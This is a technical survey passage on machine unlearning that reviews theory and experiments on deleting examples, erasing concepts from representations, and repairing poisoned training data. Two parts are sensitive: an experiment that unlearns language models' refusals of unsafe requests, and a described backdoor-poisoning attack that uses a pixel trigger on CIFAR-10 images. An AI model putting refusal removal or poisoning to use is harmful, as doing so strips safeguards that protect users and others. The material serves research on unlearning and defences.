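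No finite ε works for every dataset when the model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. This is true even if each request deletes only one example. One reason is that the classifier's weight vector can be arbitrarily long. But even if only the vector's direction matters, two datasets can produce the same classifier and then, after the same deletion, require weight vectors at right angles to each other.

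The problem also arises for every class of at least two concepts with a finite teaching dimension, provided that the learner picks the concept that makes the fewest mistakes. For example, a classifier might choose among the 27 concepts of the chess example using four copies of the three items that single out "a question", plus the three items that single out "about chess". "A question" gets at most three items wrong, all among the last three, while every other concept gets at least four wrong, because it makes at least one mistake in each copy. The classifier therefore picks "a question". If someone deletes the twelve copied items, retraining gives "about chess". If the last three items had singled out "in English" instead, the original classifier and the request would have been the same, but retraining would have given "in English".

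A learner can avoid the problem by storing more than it needs for its ordinary task, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much more. In one case, a learner returns the smallest positive example among 1,000 examples drawn from about a million possible values. For one way of generating the data, its answer carries 10 bits of information about them, but the model would have to carry at least 5,000 bits to support the exact deletion of any 500 examples. In a similar construction for ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, the fitted coefficients are all zero and carry no information, but supporting exact deletion of single examples would take about a fifth of a bit per training example. Both storage requirements fall if the deletion may be approximate.

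Large neural networks memorize much of their training data anyway, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a procedure could use that memorized data to delete examples with a guarantee. Their bounds don't apply to methods that also receive retained data. In the exam case, the other passing scores would be enough to determine the result, but a small random sample of them might not include the score needed.

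### The same training in a different order

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order in which a model was trained affects the results of local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when they have no retain term. A developer who adapts another company's model often doesn't know the training order.

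The theorem concerns two linear regressions with more parameters than data. One learns from dataset A and then from dataset B, and the other learns from them in the reverse order. In each stage, a penalty keeps the parameters close to where the previous stage left them, so the two models end up slightly different. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget examples. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels, and after t steps the difference between their parameters is

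$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t}\Delta\theta_0$$

where η is the step size and the rows of X are the inputs of the forget examples. Suppose there is one parameter and one forget example, with input 1, and the step size is 0.05. The difference then grows by 10 percent per step, so a gap of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that in general the gap between the two models' predictions grows at least exponentially. After enough steps, the two can't both be close to the same retrained model. Comparing each with a reference retrained in its own order wouldn't rescue the method, because the distance between two fixed references doesn't grow.

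The proof requires long runs of gradient ascent, which tend to ruin a model whatever its history. Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on general instructions, facts about the fictional writers in the TOFU dataset, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests, varying only whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. Then they made the models unlearn the refusals. One pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusal phrases in Llama-3.1-8B by 14.9 if the refusals had come first and by 2.9 if they had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot the refusals most slowly when it had learned them last.

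Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B on how far forgetting spreads beyond the examples. They wrote 40 unsafe prompts and gave each one three answers: a refusal and two compliant answers with different wording. One compliant answer began with words like "You can try the following steps", and the other began "To make [the item], you need to". They taught the model the three answers in separate stages, in each of the six possible orders. They then applied gradient ascent only to the "following steps" wording and tracked the probability of the other compliant answer.

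In four of the six models, only the listed wording became less likely. This is under-forgetting, because these models could still comply in other words. In the remaining two, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. Those were the two models that had learned the "following steps" wording before the other two answers.

The forget set, the algorithm and the test were the same for all six models, so the difference came from their training history. The experiment shows that the same forget set and algorithm can give either result, but with one model and 40 formulaic prompts, it can't establish that learning the target early generally leads to deeper forgetting. Yu and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can be local, ignore the order of training and guarantee a match with retraining all at once. They exclude methods that use a retain set, so the question remains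 open for the common two-term objective, which uses one.

### Removing a distribution

Both results so far concern a list of examples to delete. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, come closer to concept removal. They treat the unwanted material as a probability distribution p₁, from which the available examples are a sample, and the material to keep as another distribution p₂. Their procedure deletes some of the unwanted examples and then trains a new model on what remains. The distribution p of the edited data must satisfy two conditions: KL(p₁‖p) has to be at least α, and KL(p₂‖p) can be at most ε.

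The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how much worse, on average, p predicts data from q than q does. The edited data should therefore be a poor basis for predicting the unwanted material but a good one for predicting the rest.

How far these aims conflict depends on how different the two kinds of material are. Let p₁ and p₂ be bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2, so that KL(p₁‖p₂) = 2. If the edited data match p₂ exactly, α is 2 and ε is 0. To get further from p₁, the edited data have to overshoot p₂. With a mean of 3, α rises to 4.5, but ε rises to 0.5. Write K for KL(p₁‖p₂). For bell curves of equal width, Allouah and colleagues prove that once α is at least K, the lowest possible ε is

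$$\varepsilon_{\min} = (\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K})^2$$

This is discouraging for removing dual-use knowledge. If the dangerous papers in a field closely resemble the harmless ones, KL(p₁‖p₂) is small, and the remaining data still reveal a fair amount about the dangerous papers even after all of them are deleted.

Allouah and colleagues recommend deleting the unwanted examples that lie farthest from the average of the retained ones. Suppose four retained examples average 2 and four unwanted ones have the values −3, 0, 1 and 2, so that all eight average 1. Deleting the −3 raises the overall average to 1.57, closer to the retained average. Deleting the unwanted example at 2 lowers it to 0.86, farther from the retained average. When p₁ and p₂ are close, the share of unwanted examples to delete grows, ignoring constants, as 1 − √(1 − α) for random deletion and as 1 − (1 − α)^¼ for selective deletion.

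Experiments measured how much of the unwanted data had to be deleted before a retrained model's performance on it fell by half. For photographs of cats in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, this meant deleting 80 percent of the cats at random, or 50 percent using the best selective rule. The figures were 90 and 75 percent for spam text messages, and 100 and 85 percent for profane comments. Triantafillou and colleagues left open how much of a concept an incomplete list must cover, and these results help answer that question. The models were trained from scratch on the edited data, so they learned the concept from the undeleted examples, and their remaining performance can't be attributed to a faulty unlearning algorithm.

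The conditions on the data give only a limited guarantee about the model. A predictor trained on the edited data does worse on p₁ than the best possible predictor by at least α − δ₁, where δ₁ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. Suppose the unwanted material is arithmetic problems in French and the retained material is arithmetic problems in English. The inputs differ greatly, but the same rules give the right answers, so δ₁ can account for the whole divergence, leaving no guarantee. A predictor that learned arithmetic from the English problems may still solve the French ones.

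Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergences with a test. An observer sees data and must decide whether they came from p or from p₁. For each rate of false alarms, the trade-off function T(p, p₁) gives the lowest rate of misses that any observer could achieve. The new conditions are

$$T(p, p_1) \le f_d, \qquad T(p, p_2) \ge f_c$$

where f_d and f_c are benchmark curves, such as those for two bell curves that are a certain number of standard deviations apart. The edited data must be at least as easy to tell from the unwanted material as the first benchmark pair, and at least as hard to tell from the retained material as the second.

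This definition implies the two KL conditions and limits other measures of distance, because it constrains every possible test. For bell curves of equal width, it leads to the same trade-off. If the means of p₁ and p₂ are Δ standard deviations apart and the edited data may lie up to ε from p₂, the edited data can be at most Δ + ε from p₁. In the example with means of 0, 2 and 3, this maximum is 2 + 1 = 3. Pandey and Kulkarni's guarantees for random and selective deletion reach only Δ − ε.

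Pandey and Kulkarni also find that selective deletion has a better guarantee than random deletion only when the distributions p₁ and p₂ are far enough apart and at least about half of the unwanted examples are deleted. Allouah and colleagues had found that selective deletion reduced the number of deletions needed most when the two distributions were close. With overlapping bell curves, it reached half of the maximum removal after deleting 18 percent of the unwanted examples, compared with 65 percent for random deletion. Pandey and Kulkarni compare proven bounds, which may be loose, so the measured results are probably the better guide when the distributions are close.

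Both definitions assume that someone has already sorted the examples into unwanted and retained, and Pandey and Kulkarni acknowledge that this sorting may be difficult. The sorting also determines which concept the examples represent, because the theorems apply to whatever distribution p₁ stands for. A developer who means all of chess but collects only English questions about it gets a guarantee about those English questions. In the experiment with profane comments, p₁ consisted of comments containing any of five keywords. Equally abusive comments without those keywords belonged to p₂, the material to preserve.

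### Removing a direction

Some methods remove a concept from a model's internal representations instead of from its data. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a representation whether the concept is present, and then remove the direction the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail when the concept is correlated with a feature the model needs for another task.

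Suppose a network represents each text with two numbers. The first is positive for questions and negative for prose, and the second is positive for texts about chess and negative for other texts. The task is to recognize questions, and the concept to remove is chess. Half the texts are about chess. Three quarters of the chess texts are questions, and three quarters of the others are prose.

| Text | Share of the data | Original vector | After projection |
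|---|---|---|---|
| Chess question | 3/8 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Other prose | 3/8 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Chess prose | 1/8 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Other question | 1/8 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number alone identifies every chess text, so a probe can ignore the first and still classify every text correctly. The boundary of such a probe lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest texts, which are the chess questions and the other prose. For these texts, the first number also indicates whether they are about chess. A probe that gives both numbers equal weight is just as accurate, and its boundary lies about 1.41 from the nearest texts. Training that maximizes this distance, called the margin, therefore produces the probe that uses both numbers.

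Removing the concept now means projecting every vector onto the line perpendicular to the probe's direction, (1, 1), which gives the last column of the table. The three quarters of the texts that follow the usual pattern all land on the same point, so no classifier can distinguish questions from prose among them. The other quarter keep both kinds of information, and a classifier can still use the second number to identify which of them are about chess. A chess question that started at (1, 2) would land at (−0.5, 0.5), where the original task classifier would label it as prose. Developers often repeat the procedure to remove traces of the concept, but here a second projection would reduce every vector to zero.

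Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe is slanted whenever the task features can separate the examples nearest the ideal probe's boundary. They also prove that later projections can't undo the damage from the first. The proofs assume that the network is frozen, that concept and task occupy separate coordinates, and that training maximizes the margin. A related theorem covers adversarial removal, which trains the network to make a probe fail.

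Their experiments don't make these assumptions. In one, a language model classified whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words, which are common in contradictions. Kumar and colleagues started with a classifier that didn't use negation, so a correct removal would have left its predictions unchanged. After repeated projection, it did no better than chance at every nonzero level of correlation they tried. Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent harm either, because in a synthetic task, a classifier that had not used the concept came to depend on it by the time its accuracy began to drop. When the concept and task labels agreed in 80 percent of cases, changing the concept in the text then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

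Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid the probe. They prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss, exactly when texts with and without the concept have the same average vector. One direction of the proof takes a line. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average vector, so if the averages coincide, the vectors are no help. LEACE makes them coincide with the smallest possible mean squared change:

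$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the chess example, the formula is r(x) = x − ¼(x₁ + x₂)(1, 3). It moves chess questions to (0.5, −0.5), other questions to (1.5, −1.5), chess prose to (−1.5, 1.5) and other prose to (−0.5, 0.5). The first number is still positive for every question and negative for every piece of prose, so the task of telling them apart can still be done.

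Information about chess also remains, which the guarantee allows. Chess texts and other texts now both average (0, 0), so a new linear probe trained with an ordinary loss would learn nothing. But the four types of text still occupy four different points, so a nonlinear classifier could identify every chess text. Even a threshold set by hand at zero on the first number would classify three in four texts correctly, because the theorem covers convex losses, not accuracy.

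Among questions alone, moreover, a linear classifier can separate chess from other topics perfectly, since the first number is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this kind of leak is unavoidable. Suppose that chess texts and other texts had the same average m₁ among questions and the same average m₀ among prose. Their overall averages would then differ by

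$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where β is the share of questions among chess texts minus their share among other texts, here 3/4 − 1/4. LEACE requires this difference to be zero. Unless β is zero, m₁ must then equal m₀, and a linear probe for questions would have nothing to use. A method can therefore equalize the averages overall or within each group, but it can't do both and keep the task.

He and colleagues propose a variant that equalizes them within each group. In the chess case, it deletes only the second number, as the probe was supposed to do. An observer can still guess that a question is probably about chess, but only because most questions in these data are. The variant requires labels for which texts are questions as well as which are about chess. Its guarantee, like that of LEACE, covers only the data used to fit it and may not hold for new texts.

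### What the examples have to settle

The argument from the exam marks also applies to concept removal, but here the missing information is the developer's intention. Suppose two developers give the same model, forget set and retain set to the same procedure. One means the concept to be "about chess" and the other means "a chess question". The procedure has to treat them alike, although their reference models differ. Here even the full training data wouldn't help, because it is the same for both developers.

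Seven concepts fit the careless choice of examples. If their reference models are clearly distinct, then for at least one of these concepts the procedure produces the right kind of model at most one time in seven. This limit describes the worst case, and a procedure biased toward natural concepts would serve most developers better.

The examples have to supply whatever that preference leaves open. In the two-dimensional case, this information comes from the rarer texts, which are chess prose and questions about other things. Without them, "about chess" and "a question" would apply to the same texts, and no method could remove one and keep the other. Adding more chess questions and ordinary prose would only strengthen the correlation. As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues suggest creating pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, but they note that its success depends on how varied the pairs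 are.

An algorithm may fail even with the right examples. The slanted probe's data included chess prose and other questions, but the probe still mixed the two features. The variant of LEACE separated them using the same texts and one more label for each, so the probe's failure was due to its algorithm.

Examples can sometimes make up for information that the developer lacks. The developer of a Llama model like those Yu and colleagues trained might be unable to find out the order in which it learned its answers. But if the developer put both compliant wordings in the forget set, gradient ascent would act on both directly, so removing the second wording would no longer depend on whether forgetting spread from the first.

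## Experiments with a planted shortcut

Ordinary photographs and texts differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature a network has lost. Researchers can plant one misleading feature, or shortcut, in a dataset they build and then measure what happens to that feature. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*. They introduced the term "shortcut unlearning" for when a model loses a shortcut instead of the target concept.

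### Birds on water and birds on land

Waterbirds is the best known of their three datasets. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the dataset's makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The class "waterbird" contains seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and the class "landbird" contains all other birds. In the standard training data, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or a lake and 95 percent of the landbirds appear in a forest. A classifier can therefore label most of the training images correctly from the background alone.

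The second dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), links human actions to particular places. Kwon and colleagues made the third, Biased NICO++, from a larger collection of labelled photographs. They heavily over-sampled pictures of each animal in its most common setting, such as cows on grass and lizards on rock, and kept very few pictures of it elsewhere.

An image is typical if it has the usual background for its class and atypical if it doesn't. Kwon and colleagues give the ratio of typical to atypical training images as 99.5 to 0.5 for all three datasets, although their Waterbirds results fit the standard ratio of 95 to 5 better. The test sets contain equal numbers of typical and atypical images.

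They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each dataset for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then picked one class at random, put every training image of that class into the forget set, and ran each unlearning method for one epoch. Most of the methods, including NegGrad (plain gradient ascent), used no retain set.

### Typical images resist forgetting

Kwon and colleagues found that, under NegGrad, the network forgot typical images more slowly than atypical ones, even though it had learned the typical ones sooner. Accuracy on atypical images of the forgotten class went up. They also trained a linear probe to identify the background from the network's internal representation, and the probe did much worse after unlearning. They conclude that the network had relied mainly on the background, and that unlearning erased this dominant feature and left the features of the bird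 itself.

The table gives the percentage of images of the forgotten Waterbirds class that the model still labelled correctly. Bad Teaching trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set, SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget set, and CUPID is Kwon and colleagues' method. Kwon and colleagues report the overall accuracy, the accuracy of the better-remembered group and the gap between the groups. The columns for typical and atypical images are calculated from these figures.

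| Method | All training images | Typical | Atypical | Balanced test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teaching | 88.35% | 91.75% | 23.19% | 56.02% |
| SalUn | 37.05% | 38.08% | 17.39% | 15.06% |
| NegGrad | 34.96% | 36.41% | 7.24% | 23.49% |
| Random labels | 18.20% | 19.08% | 1.45% | 9.34% |
| CUPID | 6.91% | 7.27% | 0% | 6.02% |
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The methods rank differently on the other datasets. NegGrad left 58.59 percent on the BAR training images and 22.33 percent on Biased NICO++, while Bad Teaching left 36.27 percent on BAR and 53.61 percent on Biased NICO++. CUPID left less than 8 percent on both.

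The evidence for the first finding is good, since typical images kept a higher accuracy than atypical ones under every approximate method on all three datasets. But this doesn't show that the network lost the shortcut, because cross-entropy, the usual loss function, would produce the same pattern for any images that the network classifies confidently. Its gradient with respect to the score of the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The gradient is 0.001 at p = 0.999 and 0.2 at p = 0.8, which is 200 times as large. A short run of gradient ascent will therefore hardly affect the images that the network classifies most confidently, regardless of the reason for its confidence.

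The second finding is harder to assess because the tables don't include the original network. A network that had lost the background feature and kept the bird features should recognize typical and atypical images about equally well, but after NegGrad the network recognized 36 percent of the typical images and 7 percent of the atypical ones. The 7 percent is the reported rise if the original network recognized fewer atypical images than that, but if it recognized most of them, NegGrad made it forget nearly all of them. Bad Teaching barely affected recognition of the typical images, and the network still recognized 23 percent of the atypical ones afterward, which suggests that the original figure was above 7 percent. Kwon and colleagues describe the loss on atypical images both as climbing very high and as dropping sharply, so the improvement may have been a partial recovery during the run.

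That leaves the probe as the most direct evidence that the network lost information about the background. Whether this information is lost may depend on the method. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) applied several methods designed to break the link between background and bird type in Waterbirds, and found that the background stayed almost as readable as before.

### How CUPID separates the bird from the background

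CUPID stands for Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement. It needs neither background labels nor a retain set, and it works in three steps.

**Partition the forget set.** For each image x, CUPID moves the network's parameters θ a small distance η in the direction that raises the loss on that image fastest. The resulting increase in loss is the image's sharpness:

$$\omega(x) = L\left(\theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta,x)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta,x)\rVert},\; x\right) - L(\theta,x)$$

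Kwon and colleagues expect atypical images to have high sharpness and typical images to have low sharpness, because the network has learned a rule that covers all the typical ones. Their measurements show this pattern, although the two groups overlap. CUPID treats the sharpest 5 percent of the forget set as images the network recognizes by the object itself, and the rest as images it recognizes by the shortcut.

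CUPID then scores each parameter by ½θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the average curvature of the loss on the sharp images with respect to that parameter. This score estimates how much the loss would rise if the parameter were set to zero, and researchers first used it to decide which parameters they could delete from a network. CUPID assigns the higher-scoring half of the parameters to the "causal pathway" and the rest to the "bias pathway".

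**Route the gradients.** Let g_f be the average gradient over the whole forget set and g_c the average over the sharp images. CUPID splits g_f into a part along g_c and a remainder:

$$g_{\text{proj}} = \frac{g_f \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\, g_c, \qquad g_{\text{bias}} = g_f - g_{\text{proj}}$$

The causal pathway moves along g_proj, with more weight on sharper images, and the bias pathway moves along g_bias. Adding the three steps to NegGrad one at a time lowered the remaining accuracy on the Waterbirds training images from 34.96 percent to 20.38, then 14.56, then 6.91 percent.

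The method assumes that sharpness shows how the network recognizes an image. But for a small step, ω(x) is roughly η times the length of the gradient, so the sharpest images are those with the largest gradients. An atypical background can cause a large gradient, but so can a blurred photograph or a wrong label. CUPID also assumes that the forget set contains some atypical images and that different parameters handle the object and the shortcut.

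The results suggest that the first assumption need not hold exactly. On BAR, only 0.5 percent of the forget set is atypical, so at least nine tenths of the sharpest 5 percent would be typical images even if the ranking were perfect. CUPID still did far better than the alternatives there. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the partition is impure and think that the easier images may keep g_c from depending too much on a few outliers. The improvement might then come from a general emphasis on difficult images rather than from separating bird and background. However, accuracy on the retained classes in the BAR test images was lower after CUPID (88.19 percent) than after NegGrad (90.60 percent) or retraining (93.84 percent).

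### When the list is complete

In these experiments the forget set contained the whole class, including the atypical images. In the notation of Triantafillou and colleagues, S equals S-full, so data deletion and concept removal have the same reference model. Missing forget examples therefore can't explain why NegGrad left more than a third of the class in place. They could be an explanation if the developer had listed only waterbirds on water.

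The failure resembles goal misgeneralization in that the network followed a feature that usually accompanied the intended one. But the CoinRun agent did well in its training levels and failed only when the coin moved, while NegGrad failed even on the listed images. A strict counterpart to CoinRun would be a network that forgot every listed image of a class but still recognized new ones. The results may show a little of this, because after NegGrad the network was 45 percent accurate on the better-remembered half of the new Waterbirds images and 36 percent accurate on the listed ones. Most of the failure, though, was already visible on the forget set.

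The failure is partly due to the loss, which makes this case more like the misspecified score in the boat race. NegGrad is meant to raise the average loss over the forget set, but the increase can be very uneven. Suppose the forget set has ten images. If each has a loss of 5, the network gives the right class a probability of less than 1 percent for all ten. If one image has a loss of 50 and the other nine have a loss of zero, the average is also 5, so gradient ascent on the average doesn't favor the first outcome over the second. Yet in the second, the network still recognizes nine of the ten images.

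The experiment also had no retain set, so the data contained no landbirds on water to mark that background as something to keep. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, show how much the retain set matters by using unlearning for the opposite purpose. They placed a small red square in the corner of half the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, put those pictures in the forget set and kept the other birds in the retain set. They wanted the network to lose the red square and still recognize birds. In both experiments, nearly all of the forget set consists of birds that share an extra feature. Forgetting that feature instead of the birds is what Kwon and colleagues call shortcut unlearning, but it is the result Aylapuram and colleagues wanted.

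Retained examples don't guarantee the right result, however. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove this for a small network whose inputs contain a shortcut and a second, more complicated feature. The shortcut always agrees with the label. The second feature is the product of two numbers, and the sign of this product agrees with the label in the retained data and disagrees with it in the data to delete. Suppose the deleted data make up 1 percent of the total. The product has size 0.01 in the retained data and 0.99 in the deleted data, so the two contributions cancel:

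$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

A network trained on all the data therefore learns only the shortcut. A network retrained without the 1 percent learns the product, and the shortcut's share of its internal representation shrinks towards zero. To match retraining, an unlearning method has to teach the original network the product, which it never learned.

Training on random labels for the deleted data doesn't achieve this. The strength of the shortcut relative to the product should approach zero, but it approaches (1 − ε)/2ε, where ε is the deleted fraction. In this case, that limit is 49.5. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the limit stays the same if the method also trains on the retained data. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but if the shortcut is strong enough, it takes almost as long as retraining. The construction is artificial, and the network has only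 three inputs, but it shows that an algorithm can keep a shortcut even when the forget and retain sets are both complete.

### Why a retrained classifier scores zero

Retraining left an accuracy of 0 percent on the forgotten class in all three of Kwon and colleagues' datasets. This standard is trivial to meet in Waterbirds, because removing one of its two classes leaves a single label for every remaining image. A program that ignores its input and always answers "landbird" would match the retrained network's scores of 100 percent on the retained class and 0 percent on the forgotten one.

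With more classes, the retrained network has to learn something about the images, but the zero is still nearly automatic. A classifier computes a score for each class k,

$$z_k(x) = w_k^{\top}\phi(x) + b_k$$

where φ(x) is the network's internal representation of the image, w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant called the output bias. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, point out that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to b_k is p_k − 1 when k is the correct class and p_k when it isn't. If no training image belongs to class k, the gradient is always positive, so each step of plain gradient descent lowers b_k. The network learns never to give that answer, whether or not it could recognize the objects.

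Zheng and colleagues then tested how much forgetting this one number could produce. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, subtracted 15 from the output bias of one class and changed nothing else. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20 percent to zero. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 95.53 to 96.14 percent, because the network no longer misclassified their images as the forgotten class. The operation took less than a hundred-thousandth of the time that retraining takes. It beat most of the published methods they compared on the usual measures of forgetting, retention and speed, although the network's representation of every image was unchanged.

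Their experiment is better evidence about the measure than about published methods, because they didn't find that those methods rely on such an extreme shift. In the other methods they tested, the average output biases of the forgotten and retained classes differed by less than 1. When they removed one CIFAR-10 class, retraining produced a difference of about 0.16.

Other parts of the final layer can have the same effect. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) let several methods change only the final layer, which contains the weights and output biases. Under this restriction, NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain loss), random labels and SalUn all reduced accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero. When the methods could change the whole network, the weights for the forgotten class still came to point away from the representation of its images, which continued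 to form a distinct cluster. After random-label unlearning, a new linear probe identified the forgotten class with 92.49 percent accuracy, compared with 94.02 percent for the original network.

A probe trained on the retrained network's representation also did well, recognizing 77.35 percent of the images of a CIFAR-10 class that the network had never been trained on. For one class of CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, the probe reached 85.20 percent, more than the 75 percent it reached on the original network. Features that a network learns from cats and horses are evidently useful for recognizing dogs. So neither a successful probe nor a score of zero is enough to tell whether unlearning worked.

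Retraining does change the representation, however, in ways that unlearning often fails to match. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten CIFAR-10 networks without one class and measured how similarly different networks arrange images of that class, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. The average similarity to these ten was 0.80 for another retrained network and 0.58 for the original network. SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from its former outputs on the forget set, reduced accuracy on the class to zero but also lowered the similarity to 0.52, so by this measure it moved the original network further from the retrained ones.

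Such differences can affect how well a network learns a new task. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then trained only a new final layer on each network to classify flowers. The retrained network reached 90.29 percent accuracy and the original 89.71 percent, but the network that had unlearned with random labels reached only 75.46 percent. It had lost features that retraining would have kept, and a test on the deleted classes can't detect this over-forgetting.

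Retraining would be a more informative reference in Aylapuram and colleagues' setting. A network retrained without the birds that carry a red square is trained on other birds and can still output "bird", so its accuracy on the deleted images depends on what it has learned about birds.

### From image labels to text

None of these experiments used a language model, and Gao and colleagues leave such models to future work. The finding most likely to carry over is that well-learned examples are hard to unlearn. Language models also use a softmax over possible outputs and train with cross-entropy, so gradient ascent starts with small gradients on the passages they predict most confidently. Consistent with this, Krishnan and colleagues found that gradient ascent lowered biography completion less for people whose biographies had appeared often in training.

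Zheng and colleagues' trick has no close equivalent in language models, which have an output for each word or part of a word but none for a topic. Lowering the score of "Challenger" everywhere would stop a model from writing the name, but the model could still describe a shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Refusal training is closer, since it can change the answer while leaving the knowledge in place.

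Retraining a language model wouldn't guarantee a score of zero either, because the forget set is rarely complete and the model could still answer from other documents. Developers of language models also lack labels for the features that correlate with the target concept. In Waterbirds, a researcher can count how many birds appear on the unusual background, but a set of questions about the Challenger disaster has no labels for style, vocabulary or length. Researchers have to guess which of these might act as a shortcut before they can test it, as they do in experiments with trigger words.

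## Experiments with incomplete and over-broad forget sets

In the Waterbirds experiments, the forget set contained every training image of the class the researchers wanted to remove. Developers rarely have such a complete list. They may find only part of the relevant data or include facts the model never learned. Researchers have tested both kinds of forget set, and their results seem to conflict. Some models lost little beyond the listed items, while others lost a whole subject after training on 5% of the examples.

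### Corrupted data that nobody found

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced corrective unlearning, which is for developers who discover after training that some of their data were wrong or tampered with. They assume that the developer inspects a random part of the data and finds a random share α of the manipulated examples. The goal is to repair the model on every input that the manipulation affects, so this is a form of concept removal in which the developer has S but not S-full.

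The experiments manipulated CIFAR-10 in two ways. The first was a poisoning attack that turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 of the 50,000 training images and gave all 500 the same wrong label. The network learned to assign any picture with the white pixels to that class. The second manipulation labeled half of the cat images "dog" and half of the dog images "cat".

They then retrained the network from scratch without the manipulated examples the developer had found. With the swapped labels, accuracy on cats and dogs improved steadily as α rose. With the poison, retraining brought no improvement when α was below 80 percent. Even at 80 percent, about 100 poisoned images remained, and these were enough to keep the attack working, though they made up only a fifth of a percent of the training data. Retraining perfectly deletes the listed examples, so the incomplete list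 caused the failure, not the algorithm.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an approximate method, did much better than retraining at removing the effect of the poison. SSD estimates how much each parameter matters to the forget set and to the retain set, and shrinks the parameters with an unusually high ratio of the first to the second. It removed the poison's effect when the developer had found only 50 of the poisoned images, or 10 percent, although accuracy on other images fell by about 9 percentage points. It did not reduce the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters had ratios as high as 800 for the poison, whereas none reached 200 for the swapped labels. Apparently the model's response to the white pixels depended on a few parameters that SSD could find, while its confusion of cats and dogs depended on many.

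Some tasks can also make up for an incomplete forget set. Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB worked well even at low α on medical scans with only two possible labels, because moving the model away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

### Why a network relearns regular corruption

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, describe such tasks along two dimensions. The first is the discovery rate, which is the share α. The second is the regularity of the corruption, which is how closely the corrupted examples resemble one another. They suggest measuring regularity by how often a model trained on some of the corrupted examples gives the corrupted label to one it has not seen. Random wrong labels have low regularity, swapped cat and dog labels medium, and a poison trigger high.

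Suppose that 1,000 training images are corrupt and the developer finds and deletes half of them. If the corruption consists of random wrong labels, a network retrained on the remaining data may memorize the other 500 errors, but this doesn't affect how it classifies the deleted images, so about half the damage is gone. If all 1,000 images instead carry a trigger paired with a wrong label, the network learns that association from the remaining 500 and applies it to the deleted images and to any new image with the trigger, so deleting half of the poisoned images achieves almost nothing. Any method that fine-tunes on the retain set has the same problem, because the retain set includes the 500 images the developer missed.

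Regularity also helps the developer. If a few poisoned images are enough for a model to learn the rule, a few should also be enough for an unlearning method to detect it, as they were for SSD. REM is designed to use this information without relearning the corruption from the retain set.

REM first applies NPO to the discovered examples alone until the network's accuracy on them falls below a threshold. This damages the network's general accuracy, and the only data available to repair it still contain undiscovered corruption. REM therefore adds new neurons for the repair phase. Each training image passes through all the old neurons and a random selection of the new ones, but the discovered corrupted images all share one selection. Meanwhile, REM continues to unlearn these images from the old neurons, so the network can most easily learn their wrong labels through the new ones. The network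 should tend to learn the undiscovered corrupted images the same way. Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

In a poisoning test with half of the corrupted images discovered, nearly all corrupted images initially triggered the attack. After REM, the old neurons alone gave the attacker's label about 10 percent of the time, the chance level for ten classes. To compare methods, Schoepf and colleagues multiplied accuracy on the corrupted images, measured against their true labels, by accuracy on clean test images. Averaged over ten discovery rates and the three kinds of corruption, REM scored 73.4, retraining 48.5, and the untreated network 31.7. Gradient ascent is crude but never trains on a contaminated retain set, and it scored 55.5 despite poor results on irregular corruption.

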